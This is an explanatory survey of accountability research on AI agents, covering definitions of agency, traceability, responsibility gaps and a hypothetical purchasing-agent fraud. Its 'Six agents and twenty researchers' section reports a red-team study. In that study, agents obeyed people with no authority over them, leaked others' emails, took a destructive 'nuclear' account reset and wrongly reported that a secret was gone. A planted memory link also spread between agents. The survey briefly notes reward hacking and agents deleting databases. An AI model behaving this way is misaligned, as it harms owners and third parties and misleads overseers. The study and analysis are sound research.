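# Harms and traceability of AI agents in accountability research

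## What do accountability researchers mean by an agentic system?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by acting in the world, with little supervision and without step-by-step instructions. Most current agents are language models connected to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment account. Since 2023, researchers who study the social effects of algorithms have argued that these systems cause distinct harms, and have proposed ways to trace what agents do and for whom.

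Much of this work appears at two conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The field developed around automated decisions about people, such as which applicants an employer interviews, who gets credit or a welfare payment, and where the police patrol. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, an early statement addressed to developers and product managers, lists dynamic pricing, employment practices and criminal sentencing as processes that already relied on algorithms. It says accountability includes an obligation to report, explain or justify such decisions.

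### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" has many other senses. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions. One conception dominates at FAccT, as *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (Poechhacker and Kacianka, 2021) observed. It comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the European Union, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

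A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist, but it has to be a specific person or body. An agency that publishes its figures for anyone to read is transparent but not yet accountable in this sense, because nobody has to examine the figures or demand an explanation of them. Bovens also includes the possibility of consequences in the definition, though they need not actually be imposed. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, may still be very effective in securing redress. A complete record of what an AI agent did gives a forum evidence to examine, but under this definition someone must also have the standing to ask questions and the power to attach consequences to the answers.

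In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, Wieringa (2020) applied this definition to algorithms. She collected 242 articles from 2008 to 2018, narrowed them to 93 core ones and organised them by the elements of Bovens's relation. In her version, many actors, including decision makers, developers and users, may each owe an account to several forums inside or outside their own organisation. The account may concern part of the system or all of it. With so many contributors, it can be hard to hold any one of them to account, which is known as the problem of many hands.

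Accountability research usually treats people and organisations as the actors. In *Follow the Norm*, an AIES paper, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) still work with the definitions of Bovens and Wieringa, and note that an AI system lacks the legal personhood to be a real actor. They treat the system as a "proxy actor" whose stated reasons an auditor can examine, but only as a methodological device that makes no claim about moral standing. Cranefield and Oren go further and ask what a program would need in order to give accounts to other agents and demand accounts from them. Theirs is a research agenda for software design, whereas most of the accountability literature asks how people can answer for what software does.

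### Four characteristics of agency

The usual starting point for the word "agentic" in this field is a FAccT paper by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. It does not sort systems into agents and non-agents. It names four characteristics, each a matter of degree, which tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal that its operators or designers set when nobody has spelled out how.
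- Directness of impact: how far the system's actions affect the world with no human stepping in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far the system behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far someone has designed or trained the system to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to predict over a long horizon.

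The paper illustrates the idea with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, open the results, read the papers, follow up their bibliographies, take notes and edit the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. It searches the internet and compiles the related work itself, as WebGPT, an early language model with web access, could do "to some extent". This spares the user from specifying which papers are relevant, but also removes their control over the choice. The example illustrates underspecification better than directness of impact, since a literature review changes little until someone reads it. It has also dated quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, reports that by 2025 agents had begun to write papers that passed academic peer review.

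Part of the intuition comes from principal–agent theory in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. The two have different information and incentives, and the principal does not dictate how the agent does the work. Chan and colleagues (2023) treat humans as the principal and algorithmic systems as the agent.

The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency. It borrows a definition of autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period, which many factory robots easily meet. But because these robots work strictly within the factory and affect only the intended outcome, such as the product on the line, the paper concludes that they are autonomous but have no agency. This conclusion is a little odd, since the paper otherwise treats agency as a matter of degree and says that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. It is arguably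 safer to say that such a robot has very little agency. An engineer has typically fixed its movements in advance, which leaves almost nothing underspecified, and its effects are confined to the factory.

Automated decision-making, the field's older subject, also takes the human out of the decision, and Chan and colleagues (2023) present their work on agentic systems as a continuation of it. They see two differences. The first is that agentic systems work without low-level instructions. An employer who uses a program to score applications and reject those below a cut-off has fixed the inputs, the outputs and what happens next. An agent told to fill the vacancy might search for candidates, write to them and arrange interviews in an order nobody specified. The second difference is the setting, since the 2023 paper is concerned with systems that can make decisions in open-ended environments over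 long periods without human intervention. Such systems were not widely deployed to the public at the time, but that has changed. Staufer and colleagues report that 24 of the 30 agents they studied were released, or received major agentic updates, in 2024 and 2025.

This use of "agency" does not concern consciousness or moral standing. Chan and colleagues (2023) chose the word to counter the view that developers fully control how their systems behave, and they insist that it does not shift moral responsibility from people to machines. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and they see no reason why human principals should escape responsibility for software. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build and run the systems. Chan and colleagues share this concern. They also worry about a responsibility gap, a supposed case in which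 a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. They conclude that such problems are a reason to examine the agency of these systems closely.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and arrived at four components of agency, which are autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much effect a system can have on its environment), goal complexity and generality. The 2023 paper, by contrast, had separated autonomy from agency. It also did not include generality, which affects which systems count as agents. Its main cases include recommendation systems that learn by trial and error to keep people on a social media platform. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel characterise agents as acting across multiple domains, which would presumably make a recommender a borderline case. Usage remains loose. *Human Attribution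 of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study, notes the lack of consensus and uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably.

Anyone who wants to count agents has to draw a line somewhere. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, the predecessor of the 2025 catalogue, adopted the four characteristics from 2023 and left out systems without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could search the web. They listed 67 systems. Staufer and colleagues replaced this comparison with a set of working tests, all of which a system had to pass:

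| Property | Working test in the 2025 index |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Performs most of a task independently, though it may rely on a person for critical decisions |
| Goal complexity | Reliably makes at least three tool calls on its own, from a high-level description of the task |
| Interaction with its environment | Has write access to a computer and can choose between tools |
| Generality | Handles vague instructions and adapts to new, related tasks |

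The later index covered 30 systems, down from 67, because it set out to study fewer systems in greater depth and required them to be publicly available and general-purpose. The drop therefore does not mean that there were fewer agents. The later index uses "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without implying human-like intention.

### The parts of an agent and the parties behind it

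A language model alone produces text, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) did not count the models of the time as agents. Scaffolding makes a model more agentic. It is software around the model that supplies further prompts, a memory, planning steps and access to tools. In AutoGPT, an early example, the model receives a high-level goal and produces reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and an action. The action may be a call to a tool, meaning an outside service such as a flight-booking site. Agents often reach tools through an API, an interface for programs rather than people. The result returns to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. A run is one complete attempt at a task, with all its steps and tool calls.

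During a run, an agent may also start a sub-agent, another agent that does part of the task. It can do this just by calling a copy of itself through an API. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

Several parties are involved in an agentic system. Developers build it, and they include both the company that trained the model and whoever wrote the scaffolding. The deployer operates the agent and offers it to users. Microsoft, for example, deploys OpenAI's models in its own products. The user is the person or group that instructs the agent. Tool providers maintain outside services that the agent calls, and compute providers supply the hardware. One company may hold several of these roles. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so few companies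 develop the underlying models.

These parties see different parts of an agent's activity. The deployer can generally access all of the agent's outputs. It could in principle store all the inputs too, but may choose not to, to protect users' privacy. A tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service.

### Visibility and traceability

Chan and colleagues (2024) use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It differs from explainability, which concerns why a system generated a particular output. A regulator with good visibility might know how many banks let agents approve payments but be unable to explain any single approval.

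Traceability concerns particular events. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) proposed it as a principle for putting accountability into practice, covering how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, with a link back to the responsible parties. Both definitions are mainly about how the system came about. Agents also involve delegation, which an older rule from computer security covers better. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes a design principle of the US standards institute NIST under which one can trace security-relevant actions to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". For agents, traceability is the ability to reconstruct which agent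 did what, on whose behalf and with what authority.

An action can be fully traceable and still be wrong. Azarang, who writes about releasing AI-written software, separates traceability from what he calls justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time warranted the action. He argues that only a check of justifiability can reject an action.

### A purchasing agent

A hypothetical online kitchenware shop illustrates these terms. It has six employees, and its suppliers ship directly to customers. The owner subscribes to a purchasing agent. One company trained the agent's language model. A second company wrote the scaffolding and runs the agent as a service, so it is both a developer and the deployer. The shop is the user. The owner instructs the agent to keep the best-selling items available at the lowest price within a monthly budget and gives it access to the shop's payment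 account and order file.

One weekend, the regular supplier of a frying pan runs out of stock. The agent starts a sub-agent to find a replacement. The sub-agent finds a seller with a low price on an online marketplace and orders 40 pans for $2,400, paying through a payment service. The marketplace and the payment service are tool providers. The seller asks where to deliver, and the sub-agent sends a file with the names, addresses and telephone numbers of 40 customers, none of whom know that an agent is involved.

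The seller is a fraud and no pans exist. Nobody at the shop chose the seller, approved the payment or saw the file before it went out. The owner learns of the order three weeks later, when customers write to ask where their pans are.

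## Why did they argue that growing agency needed attention of its own?

In their 2023 paper on increasingly agentic systems, Chan and colleagues argued that researchers should try to anticipate algorithmic harms as well as record those that had already happened. The owner of the kitchenware shop, for example, learned about the order of pans only after the money and the customers' addresses had gone. Chan and colleagues expected systems to keep becoming more agentic, because there were strong incentives to make them so and little regulation to prevent it. They also thought that agency might increase without anyone designing it.

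### The case for anticipation

Much of the evidence for the trend came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Before 2013 such programs worked mainly in a few simple domains. By 2023 DreamerV3 could collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Cicero, which combined a language model with planning algorithms, had reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. In each case the designers supplied a way of learning and did not specify how to do the task.

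The paper treats deployment separately because success at games does not show that anyone will use such systems elsewhere. Google had used reinforcement learning to control cooling in its data centres, Amazon had applied it to its supply chain, and Meta, YouTube and Spotify had built it into their recommendations. Language-model agents were only beginning to reach the public. Adept was developing ACT-1, which could supposedly find and buy an item online from a single typed command, and ChatGPT had plug-ins for Gmail and a web browser. The systems with the most freedom were still in games or in development, while the ones companies already used did fairly narrow jobs. In 2023, this evidence better supported the claim that agency was growing than any claim about how fast it was growing.

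Chan and colleagues expected AI systems to keep becoming more agentic, partly because this would save money. A more agentic system needs less human intervention by definition, so it should do many tasks more cheaply. It might also do them better, because it isn't confined to methods that people already know. Their example is move 37 in the match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move seemed confusing at the time, but AlphaGo won the match.

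The argument about cost leaves out supervision. If someone has to check everything an agent does, much of the saving disappears. Go also has a clear winner, which most commercial tasks lack. An agent that is free to find a better method may also find a bad one that scores well, which researchers call reward hacking. The paper describes a program that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners by turning in circles off the track, without ever finishing the race. Still, a company that expects savings has an incentive to deploy an agent, whether or not the savings arrive.

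Armed forces had a different motive, as they might see an advantage over opponents who still wait for human decisions. Once one country acted on this, others might feel forced to follow. Prestige also mattered to researchers, companies and states. The paper quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet" although he believed political systems would use AI to terrorise people.

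The authors did not expect the law to slow the development of agentic systems. The European Union's draft AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk, and the United Kingdom planned to regulate applications sector by sector. Neither covered that development as such, and the authors saw no clear prospect of rules that would. This premise has dated more than the others, because the EU adopted its act in 2024 with duties for developers of general-purpose models.

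Agency might also grow by accident. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, yet large models turned out to be able to do arithmetic and learn tasks from very few examples. They also reasoned much better over several steps when a prompt included the words "let's think step by step". Chan and colleagues use the term "emergent agency" for cases where such unplanned behaviour makes a system more agentic. Better reasoning helps a model with long-term planning, one of their four characteristics of agency, but training alone does not increase another, directness of impact. That grows only when somebody connects the model to tools, such as a payment account, and lets it act without approval. Chan and colleagues do not discuss this limit.

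For these reasons, the authors called for researchers to anticipate harms. Audits had been among the field's most successful methods, but an audit typically examines a system already in use. That may be too late if the damage builds up slowly or is hard to reverse, as the authors expected with agents. They suggested small experiments, simulations, scenario planning and forecasting before wide deployment. Researchers should investigate further if a simulation reveals a possible harm, but should not conclude that a system is safe just because a simulation reveals none.

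This is sensible as a rule for research, but companies and regulators cannot use it to decide when to release a system, since no early study can ever clear a system for release. The paper's nearest answer is that regulators could keep systems above an agreed level of agency out of sectors such as health care, finance and criminal justice. The authors did not say what that level would be or how to measure it.

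### Hidden choices and hidden labour

Critics who call AI agency a myth worry that saying a system "acted" will lead people to overlook its designers' choices and the often exploited workers it depends on. Chan and colleagues share this worry but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who rule out in advance that software can have agency will not recognise when they are giving up their own agency to it.

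This is a good reply for agency in the paper's narrow sense. Whether a purchasing agent can choose a supplier and pay without approval depends on how somebody set it up, and an analyst can describe that setup without concealing who was responsible for it. But the reply barely addresses the hidden workers. None of the four characteristics covers who labelled the data or under what conditions, so an analyst could assess a system on all four and never learn about these workers.

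In *Agents without Agency* (AIES 2025), Timaite and Castelle make a deeper criticism and name the 2023 paper as a target. They deny that a system can have more or less agency, and call it nonsensical to claim that agency is increasing. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they treat agency as something that people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings. On this view, one should ask when people start to treat a program as an agent, rather than how much agency it has.

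They describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise or blame and having rights and duties to act. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from the 1990s. All six included control and composition, but only one included any element of accountability.

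The distinction makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. Chan and colleagues describe the growth of something close to flexibility, and they deliberately leave accountability with humans. Timaite and Castelle are right that no list of capabilities can settle whom people should hold to account, but their argument does not rule out software coming to act with fewer instructions and over longer periods. The case for anticipating harm requires only that software can come to act this way, whether or not anyone calls it "agency".

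The two approaches can give different answers about the same year. Timaite and Castelle predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", because it still seemed absurd to blame a program, to expect it to answer for its actions, or to give it a gift and expect one in return. They may well have been right by that standard, but the releases that Staufer and colleagues counted suggest that 2025 was the year of the AI agent.

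### Systems that do not work

Agents may fail too often to be widely used. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Raji and colleagues that deployed AI systems often do not work. Some break down in unfamiliar conditions, some lack safety features, and some have an impossible task, such as inferring criminality from a person's appearance. A more agentic system has more ways to fail, which could put buyers off.

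Chan and colleagues accept that failure is a barrier to deployment but consider it a weak one. Hype and large investments encourage companies to deploy, and companies had already gone through repeated cycles of deployment and failure without stopping. Later experience gives this view some support, since companies have evidently deployed agents before making them reliable. Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe agents in live infrastructure, clinical work and legal processes in *The accountability vacuum*, an article from the newsletter of the ACM's special interest group on AI. They list deleting databases among the things these agents do, and warn that nobody can simply take back a wrong output.

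Unreliable agents can also cause harm. The sub-agent that paid a fraudulent seller for frying pans did its job badly, and the shop lost $2,400 because nobody checked the purchase before the payment went through. If a search engine had listed the same seller, the owner would have had a chance to notice the fraud before paying.

However, this reply fits awkwardly with the paper's economic argument. The economic argument is that companies will adopt agents because they are cheaper and more effective, while the reply is that companies will adopt them even if they fail. Both can be true of different products, but they lead to different harms. Unreliable agents cause errors and losses. The paper's warnings about societies that hand important functions to machines, or to the few people who run them, mostly assume agents that work well enough for people to rely on them. Evidence that agents fail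 is therefore a reason to worry more about errors and, for now, somewhat less about this kind of dependence.

### Technology as destiny

Techno-determinism is the view that technology develops along an inevitable path and that society follows. Critics argue that forecasts of ever more agentic systems encourage this view, which implies that nobody is accountable for technological progress and that regulation has no purpose. Such forecasts may also attribute social harm to the technology alone and neglect the institutions around it.

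Chan and colleagues reply that people can campaign to ban certain agentic systems while looking for ways to limit the damage if the campaign fails. They admit that work on limiting damage can make the technology look inevitable, but think careful framing helps.

The structure of their argument offers a better defence. People can change competition, prestige and a lack of regulation, which the authors classify as sociopolitical factors. They also say explicitly that any transfer of decision-making power to machines would result from collective human decisions. Some of their wording is less careful. For example, they expect the pressure to deploy to lead people to overcome or ignore the current barriers, which leaves little room for anyone to refuse. Taken literally, this would make it pointless to propose limits on computing power or official approval before release, yet the paper discusses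 both as ways to prevent harm. It is more consistent to read the forecast as a description of what will happen if nobody changes the incentives.

### The word "agent" and the question of blame

If a company says that "the agent" ordered the pans, it leaves out the people who built the agent or decided that it could pay without approval. The word "agent" could therefore shift blame from people to machines. Chan and colleagues insist that responsibility stays with humans, and they cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible. Timaite and Castelle cite a similar experimental finding that people are more likely to look for a human to hold accountable when a robot's action causes harm. Neither result suggests that the public will simply blame the machine.

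Timaite and Castelle are more worried about companies. They argue that firms have an incentive to convince the public that their models are agents, because this may later help them deflect blame. They warn that making AI agents legal persons could enable "agency washing", in which corporations avoid liability for what their products do, though they think lawmakers are unlikely to take this step soon. Their point is plausible, but an incentive to shift blame is weaker evidence than a case in which a company escaped liability by calling its model an agent.

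The 2023 paper's denial that developers fully control their systems creates a more awkward problem. Its authors object, for instance, to Wieringa's description of algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer", because it omits how learned systems respond and interact, which can lead to outcomes nobody foresaw. A company could quote this in its defence and say that it could not have known what its agent would do. The best answer is probably that poor control increases the duty of care, because a developer who knows that a system may behave unpredictably has more reason to test it, restrict it or keep it off the market. This fits the paper's demand that corporations and developers remain accountable, but its authors do not develop the idea of such a duty.

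Later criticism of the word has been as much about vagueness as about blame. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, an AIES paper, compares two papers from the same AI conference. In one, "agents" are language models linked in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they are programs that learn to play hide and seek. Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent:

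- It has a lasting and measurable effect on its environment.
- It pursues goals that adapt to the environment, through several planned steps.
- It keeps track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next.

Systems that pass the test can then differ along five dimensions, including autonomy and the ability to learn. Bent builds on the 2023 characteristics but calls the result "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical connotations of "agency". The choice of test affects which systems count as agents. A simple chatbot fails, while the examples of agents include an ordinary vacuum-cleaning robot. A factory arm that can identify parts and pick them up reaches the lowest level of agenticness, although factory robots have no agency according to the 2023 paper.

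Bent leaves open who is responsible for highly agentic systems, and does not claim that the word "agent" moves blame to machines. But a vague term can make blame harder to assign. If the seller and the buyer of an "agent" understand the word differently, they may also disagree about what the system had permission to do and who was supposed to watch it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that product descriptions are often ambiguous, sometimes so much so that a simple prompt-and-response system might qualify as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that the term still has no widely accepted definition, and cites a study whose participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was.

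Some AI sceptics do not object to the word "agents". In February 2026, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter of the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, asked whether "AI" agents were "really plotting our downfall", with quotation marks around "AI" but not "agents" in its subtitle. Medsker and Virmani make the systems the grammatical subject when they write about deleted databases, yet their article complains of a lack of accountability. A writer can evidently use the language of agents without excusing the people behind them. The risk of excusing those people is greater in a company's statement after an accident, because the company has something to gain from leaving them out.

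### The forecast and later capability

Chan and colleagues expected further scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power, to produce "appreciably more agentic" systems even without a major technical breakthrough. They did not claim that systems much more agentic than those already in development would arrive soon. They acknowledged that AI researchers had been too optimistic before, and that acting capably over long periods remained difficult for AI systems. Their forecast had no date or unit of measurement, so it would have been hard to prove wrong.

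METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has since provided a rough measure of agency. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, three months before the FAccT conference. Among models from 2025, the figure was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, but the increase from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 is still more than seventyfold. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

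The forecast was therefore right about the direction, and progress was, if anything, faster than predicted. It is less clear whether scaling alone was responsible, since developers also trained models to reason at length before answering and improved the scaffolding around them.

But METR's figure is indirect evidence about some aspects of agency, not a measure of it. The figure bears on underspecification and long-term planning, because a longer task usually leaves more steps for the system to work out. It is almost no help in judging directness of impact, which depends on the permissions people give an agent. A horizon of 16 hours means that the model fails about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, not that it worked unsupervised for that long.

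The harms predicted in the paper are harder to confirm. They include slow damage spread across society and communities losing power over their own decisions. To confirm them, researchers would need to know where people use agents, what the agents decide, what happens to those affected and what would have happened without the agents. Test results on software tasks provide none of this information. Some of the harms don't require high capability, since the authors point out that systems making low-stakes decisions can do serious damage when the effects add up. They had proposed measuring agency so that researchers could study when it occurs alongside observed harm. METR's figures provide part of the data for such a study, which would also need records of what agents do outside the laboratory and whom they affect.

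## Who answers for harm when an agent acts?

Nobody at the kitchenware shop chose the fraudulent seller or sent out the customers' addresses, so it is not obvious who should answer for either. Similar difficulties arose long before AI agents existed. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for harm that involves computers:

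- Many hands: no single contribution to a system seems to explain the harm.
- Bugs: people expect software to contain errors, so they tend to treat any particular error as bad luck.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for a person.
- Ownership without liability: companies claim the rights of an owner over their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

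Cooper, Moss and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, applied the list to machine learning in a 2022 FAccT paper, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They count faulty modelling assumptions and poor performance as bugs, along with coding mistakes. Chan and colleagues treat agency as distinct from a bug, and the frying pan order shows why. The sub-agent found a low price within the budget, as the owner had asked, and broke no written instruction. Anyone who calls the order a bug has to show that the instruction implied a check on the seller, and the shop and the deployer may well disagree about that.

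Sub-agents add steps to the chain of causes but no people. No person decided to start the sub-agent that found the seller, and its instructions came from another program. Contracts cover only part of the chain. The shop has one with the deployer, and the deployer presumably has one with the company that trained the model, but the 40 customers dealt only with the shop. They never accepted any disclaimer in the deployer's terms of service, but they also have no contract under which to complain to the deployer.

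An agent also makes a more convincing scapegoat than older software because it can apologise. In an experiment described below, a researcher trying to extract other people's emails accused an agent called Ash of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised for the mistake. The apology meant very little, since Ash cannot pay compensation or lose a job.

### The responsibility gap

In the problem of many hands, responsible people may exist and merely be hard to identify. Matthias (2004) went further in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do and that in some cases no human is therefore responsible for the result. His argument relies on the traditional view that people are morally responsible only for what they had some control over and could foresee.

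Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap consists of four problems. There may be nobody who deserves blame for a harm, nobody who can explain the decision that led to it, no official who can justify that decision to the public, or nobody who felt obliged to prevent the harm. These problems need different solutions. For example, better records of what an agent did would help people explain a decision but would not make anyone more culpable for it.

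Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap disagree with one another. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates one, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks responsibility is abundant, with many parties responsible for the same harm. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, reduces the gap either to the problem of many hands or to the responsibility of groups. Königs questions whether gaps are a serious problem, so he does not have to deny that they occur.

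Part of this dispute is older than AI. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect it to a long-running argument about the "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and indignation. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about having a proper target for resentment will see a responsibility gap sooner than someone who only wants the harm explained and repaired.

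The size of the responsibility gap also depends on what a person has to foresee. Matthias's premise is most convincing for particular acts. Nobody at the deployer could have predicted that a sub-agent would buy 40 pans from this seller on this weekend. But anyone who lets software buy from strangers at the lowest available price can predict that it will sooner or later encounter a fraudulent seller. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, as it usually is in negligence law, the gap covers only kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected.

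Goetze (2022) argues in the FAccT paper *Mind the Gap* that engineers must answer for what their autonomous systems do, even though they are far removed from it, because they are morally "entangled" with the systems they design. This responsibility is vicarious, meaning that a person can have it without being at fault. Similarly, a parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window apologises and pays for the glass, even though the parent didn't break it. The comparison is less helpful for a large company, where hundreds of engineers may have worked on an agent, because entanglement does not determine how much each of them owes.

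People may blame the wrong person before anyone notices a gap in responsibility. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its maker at the expense of the nearest human.

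The shop's owner is an obvious candidate. The deployer could point out that the owner gave the agent access to the payment account and then did not check its orders for three weeks. But people often trust a machine because they assume competent people designed it. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed robots into further danger during emergencies for roughly this reason. If the deployer advertised the agent as a service that needs no supervision, it seems unfair to treat the owner's trust as carelessness.

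### Six agents and twenty researchers

Much of this debate relies on imagined cases, but *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides some real ones. Its six agents used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffolding framework. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and its own virtual machine, and communicated by email and Discord. The agents could run commands freely and rewrite their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail.

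In the first of the paper's eleven main case studies, a researcher called Natalie asked Ash, an agent owned by Chris, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for alternatives and eventually proposed resetting the whole account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved this twice. Ash wiped its local email setup, lost access to its own mail and reported that the secret was gone. But Chris could still see the message on the email provider's website, and he had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

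The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. One agent, Ash, gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number but handed over the unredacted email that contained it, along with bank details. Someone also planted a link to an editable "constitution" in an agent's memory, and that agent shared the link with a second agent unprompted.

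Other attacks failed because agents refused to forge a sender's address, alter stored emails or broadcast malicious instructions to other agents. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. The software was at an early stage, and most participants were looking for weaknesses. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions, partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run. In this respect the agents were less independent than the shop's purchasing agent, which worked through a weekend with nobody watching.

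The paper asks who was at fault for the wiped email setup and lists five candidates:

- Natalie, who made the request
- Ash, which carried it out
- Chris, who had not configured access controls
- the developers of the framework, who gave the agent unrestricted access to commands
- the provider of the model, whose training left it open to this kind of pressure

Shapira and colleagues do not choose between them. They conclude that responsibility in such systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs.

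This conclusion goes further than the case supports. The researchers had a full record of the conversation and knew who had asked for what. Natalie pressed for the deletion and approved the reset, and Chris knew nothing about it beforehand. According to another part of the paper, the research team itself chose to allow unrestricted access to commands, which weakens the case against OpenClaw's developers. The paper also overstates the damage when it describes the loss as Chris's "entire mail server", since the messages survived with the email provider.

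How to weigh these contributions remained unclear. Shapira and colleagues point out that questions about fault differ between psychology, philosophy and law, but their experiment did not test any of these questions. For instance, they did not ask participants to assign blame or put the case to lawyers. The study is good evidence that agents can act against their owners' interests, but its claim about responsibility is an argument based on the cases rather than an experimental result.

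The cases show that agents cannot reliably tell who has the authority to instruct them. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text. OpenClaw's prompt names the owner, but an impostor can easily claim to be that person. The agents tended to satisfy whoever made the most urgent, recent or insistent request. Ash belonged to Chris but acted for Natalie. A complete log would show both facts, but people might still disagree about whose agent it was at the time.

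### A theorem about blame

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved that nobody can fully allocate responsibility in some groups of humans and AI agents. They start with four axioms about how to divide responsibility for an outcome:

- Attributability: only participants who causally contributed to the outcome can have a share.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share can exceed the probability they could have assigned to the outcome, given their own action and what they knew.
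- Non-vacuity: at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only where humans and AI agents form a feedback loop, in which each participant's actions eventually influence its own later situation. The AI agents must also be sufficiently autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how far the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop.

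The proof takes the smallest loop in the group, with *n* participants, and an outcome that only those participants can affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that none of them can predict this outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability bound, no share can then exceed 1 − Λ, and all the shares together come to at most *n*(1 − Λ). But completeness requires a total of 1. The two requirements contradict each other when *n*(1 − Λ) is less than 1, or in other words when

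Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

For three participants, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, their shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is assigned to no one.

The weakest premise is the foreseeability bound. Suppose the seller of the frying pans contacts a hundred shops and expects one of them to pay. The seller foresees only a 1 per cent chance of loss for any particular shop, so the bound would limit the seller's share of responsibility to 1 per cent. No court would accept this, because courts ask whether harm was foreseeable but don't cap responsibility at its probability.

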